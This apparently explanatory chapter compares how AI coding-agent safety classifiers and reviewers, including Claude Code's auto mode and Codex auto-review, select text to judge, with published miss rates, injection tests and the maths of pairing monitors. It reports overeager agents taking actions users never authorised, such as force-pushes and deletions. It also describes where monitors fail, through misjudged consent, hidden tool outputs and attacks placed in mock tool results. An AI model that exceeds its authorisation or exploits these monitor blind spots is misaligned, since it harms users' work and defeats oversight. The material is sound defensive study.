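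Sometimes the format of a message hides who wrote it. When Claude Code's main agent delegates a task to a second agent, its instructions appear where a user's message normally would. A classifier monitoring only the second agent would treat them as the user's, and the whole task would look authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier at the time of delegation, when it can still compare the instructions with the user's messages. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's actions before the results go back to the main agent.

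### The versions Anthropic compared

Anthropic tried two other selections of text. A version of the classifier that also read the agent's prose and the tool results did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic attributes this to the longer transcript, which is harder to read and gives the agent more room to influence the verdict. In the formal model, this means the extra text increased the monitor's shortfall by more than the value of the information it added.

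The other version read only the agent's commands. It had the lowest miss rate of all, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. This version is the nearest equivalent to a chat monitor that sees only the output, but in the earlier worked examples, hiding the prompt raised both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The results probably differ because a coding agent's user mostly supplies reasons to allow an action. Deleting a branch of a shared project looks dangerous if you can't see that the user asked for it, much as the leaflet looks worse without the request to translate it.

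Anthropic published no figures for either version, so the size of the differences is unknown. The commands-only version may have been better at recognising danger, or it may just have blocked more of everything. The tests of Llama Guard 3 have the same ambiguity. If the comparison used the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's published results, each action would count for about two percentage points, so a modest difference could be due to chance.

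### What the deployed version misses

Anthropic tested the version it released on three sets of actions. The intervals below follow from the published rates and sample sizes.

| Test set | Number of actions | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% misses | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% misses | 4.4% to 7.3% |

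The real overeager actions are the most informative of the three, but they include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so any that nobody noticed are missing.

A false alarm does less harm here than in a chat. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is notified and usually finds another way to do the job. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the break-even rule, a miss is therefore many times worse than a false alarm.

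In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. The classifier could already read the user's words in these cases, so the hidden text was not the main problem. Anwar and colleagues would call this an elicitation error rather than an information gap. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

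Anthropic has since added rules it calls hard denies, under which the classifier is meant to block certain actions, such as sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asked for them. To take such an action, the user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. The classifier can't miss these actions by misjudging consent, but it also blocks users who really did ask for them.

Anthropic acknowledges that hiding text from the classifier has a drawback. Suppose the agent cancels "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned. The agent may have looked the name up or invented it. The tool results would show which, but the classifier can't read them. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection.

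Even text that the classifier is supposed to read can disappear. For example, a user might tell the agent not to publish changes before the user has reviewed them, but that message may be lost if the software later shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any limit that has to last.

### The August 2026 tests

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it compared the classifier with the human approval it was replacing. An outside vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5%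 after 50 or more requests.

The comparison probably favours the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous and presumably unrelated to the tester's task. Such commands test whether a reviewer recognises danger, which the classifier does well, but hardly test whether a reviewer can judge if the user consented, where most of the classifier's known misses occurred.

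Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Adding specific facts about the project therefore helped, whereas adding the full tool results and the agent's prose had made things worse.

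Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But the newest Claude models were almost as resistant without auto mode, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so the classifier could add almost no protection in this test. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

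### A reviewer that reads more

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer that reads more of the session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It does not receive the agent's private reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it.

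Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they included injections meant to delete or alter data, although they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that real users had approved. They also acknowledge that red-teamers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

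In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without OpenAI's reviewer and 5.83% with it. The reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, even though it reads tool outputs. Nobody has run it with those outputs hidden, and the two companies' other tests used different actions, so we can't tell from the published figures which selection of text is better. OpenAI had also released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the result.

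### When the command doesn't show the harm

Auto mode's selection works when the danger is visible in the command, but many commands run code stored elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. It deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code in another because of a single line in a configuration file. This is the leaflet problem again, since an approver that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases.

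They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. This test used other companies' models for the agent and the classifier, so it is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

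Wu and colleagues then varied what their own approver could read. In some versions it also received a record of what the command had done in an isolated copy of the project.

| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
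| Full dialogue and a record of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and a record of the actual effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The full dialogue reduced harm but led the approver to block even more of the harmless twins. The record of actual effects reduced both harm and blocked twins, because it contained the one fact that distinguished the twins. Adding the dialogue to that record seemed to make the approver worse, with harm rising from one task in 102 to eight. Those numbers are small and come from single runs, but they are consistent with Anthropic's finding that extra text can hurt.

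The record also fits the rule of choosing text by its author, because monitoring software, not the agent, writes it. An attacker could still get hostile text into the record, for example through a tool's printed output, or write a tool that behaves well during testing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but did not test them.

### Guessing the prompt and marking off text

Some chat defences hide the original prompt and work from a guess at it, as AutoDefense's agents do. In backtranslation, a defence that Yihan Wang and colleagues proposed in the same year, 2024, a model guesses a prompt that could have produced the answer, and the guarded model then responds to that guess. If it refuses, the system withholds the original answer. The guess is usually a plain request without the jailbreak's disguise, so the guarded model is more likely to recognise it as harmful.

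Neither method can recover the information lost by hiding the prompt. The guessed prompt is based only on the response, so it adds no evidence about harm, and an ideal output-only monitor would gain nothing from it. Guessing can only help a real monitor make better use of the response. For the leaflet, the guess would be the same whether the user had asked for a translation or for new propaganda. For the lock, the guess would probably be a hobbyist's question.

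A designer could instead show the monitor everything and mark some of it as untrusted. Google uses both approaches in Chrome. As Parker explains, the model that plans the agent's actions has to read web pages, so Google steers it towards the user's instructions and away from any on the page. The component that checks those actions doesn't need the pages, so Google hides them from it.

Marking off text is unreliable. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested a promising version of this on models that grade other models' answers. Developers generally train models to give the most authority to the operator's instructions and the least to tool results, so they presented the untrusted answer as if a tool had returned it. Gros and Gleave expected this to make the grader harder to manipulate.

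They tested seven models on three grading tasks. For each combination of model, task and prompt layout, they ran 18 automated searches for a text that would win a good grade without a real answer, then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. In 60 comparisons between layouts with and without the mock tool, the tool made attacks more successful in 29 and less successful in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

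Putting an untrusted answer in a mock tool result can make attacks more successful, as it did when GPT-5.4 graded maths answers. With the answer in the user's message, attacks succeeded 43% of the time, and adding a plain warning not to trust the answer reduced this to 2%. With the same warning but the answer in a mock tool result, attacks succeeded 63% of the time. Gros and Gleave suggest that training also teaches models to treat tools as a source of facts, which makes a false claim more convincing when it appears in a tool result. The warning alone is not dependable either, because it did not generally help on a task that scored answers from 1 to 10.

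These graders were not safety monitors, and each attack had to use the same text for every question. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a monitor will ignore a passage because the designer has labelled it untrusted. They also matter for output-only monitors, which must read the response even though it is untrusted.

### Using two monitors together

An operator could also run an output-only monitor alongside an exchange monitor and block an answer if either one flags it. Suppose their miss rates are 25% and 10%, as in the earlier example, their false alarm rates are 2% and 1%, and their mistakes are independent. A harmful answer then gets through only if both monitors miss it, which happens 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% of the time. Because either monitor can also block a harmless answer, the combined false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%.

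If blocking instead requires both monitors to agree, misses rise to 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 = 32.5% and false alarms fall to 0.02%. Claude Code's two stages work this way, which is why the second stage cuts false alarms sharply but adds misses.

If 100 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful, letting either monitor block an exchange would prevent 7.5 of the exchange monitor's 10 misses but add about 196 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

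Two real monitors are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Both read the same response, so an unusual style or an obscure code may confuse both. They may also share training data or a base model. The pair's miss rate depends on the share of the exchange monitor's misses that the other monitor also misses. If that share is 25%, the same as the other monitor's overall miss rate, the pair misses 2.5% of harmful exchanges. If it is 50%, the pair misses 5%. If it is 100%, the other monitor prevents no misses and can only add false alarms.

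The operator could also use the exchange monitor alone and lower its threshold until it produces the same extra false alarms. If its scores for harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, allowing 3% false alarms would cut its misses from 10% to about 4.2%. At that false alarm rate, the pair does better only if the output-only monitor misses less than about 42% of the harmful exchanges that the exchange monitor misses at its original threshold.

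Anthropic's study of paid testers shows this kind of overlap even between people and a classifier. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but Anthropic reports that they refused only six. Blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode refused would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, instead of to about 100.

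A pair of monitors is most useful when an attack can reach only one of them. The next table uses the earlier example, in which half of the harmful exchanges carry an injection, and assumes that the monitors' other mistakes are independent.

| Effect of the injections | Misses per 100 harmful exchanges, exchange monitor | Output-only monitor | Either can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fool neither monitor | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
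| They always fool the exchange monitor, through the prompt | 55 | 25 | 13.8 |
| They also reach the response and always fool both | 55 | 62.5 | 51.3 |

In the second row, the output-only monitor still catches three-quarters of the harmful exchanges that carry an injection, so the pair misses far fewer than either monitor alone. In the third row, the guarded model has repeated the hostile text in its answer, and adding the output-only monitor hardly helps.
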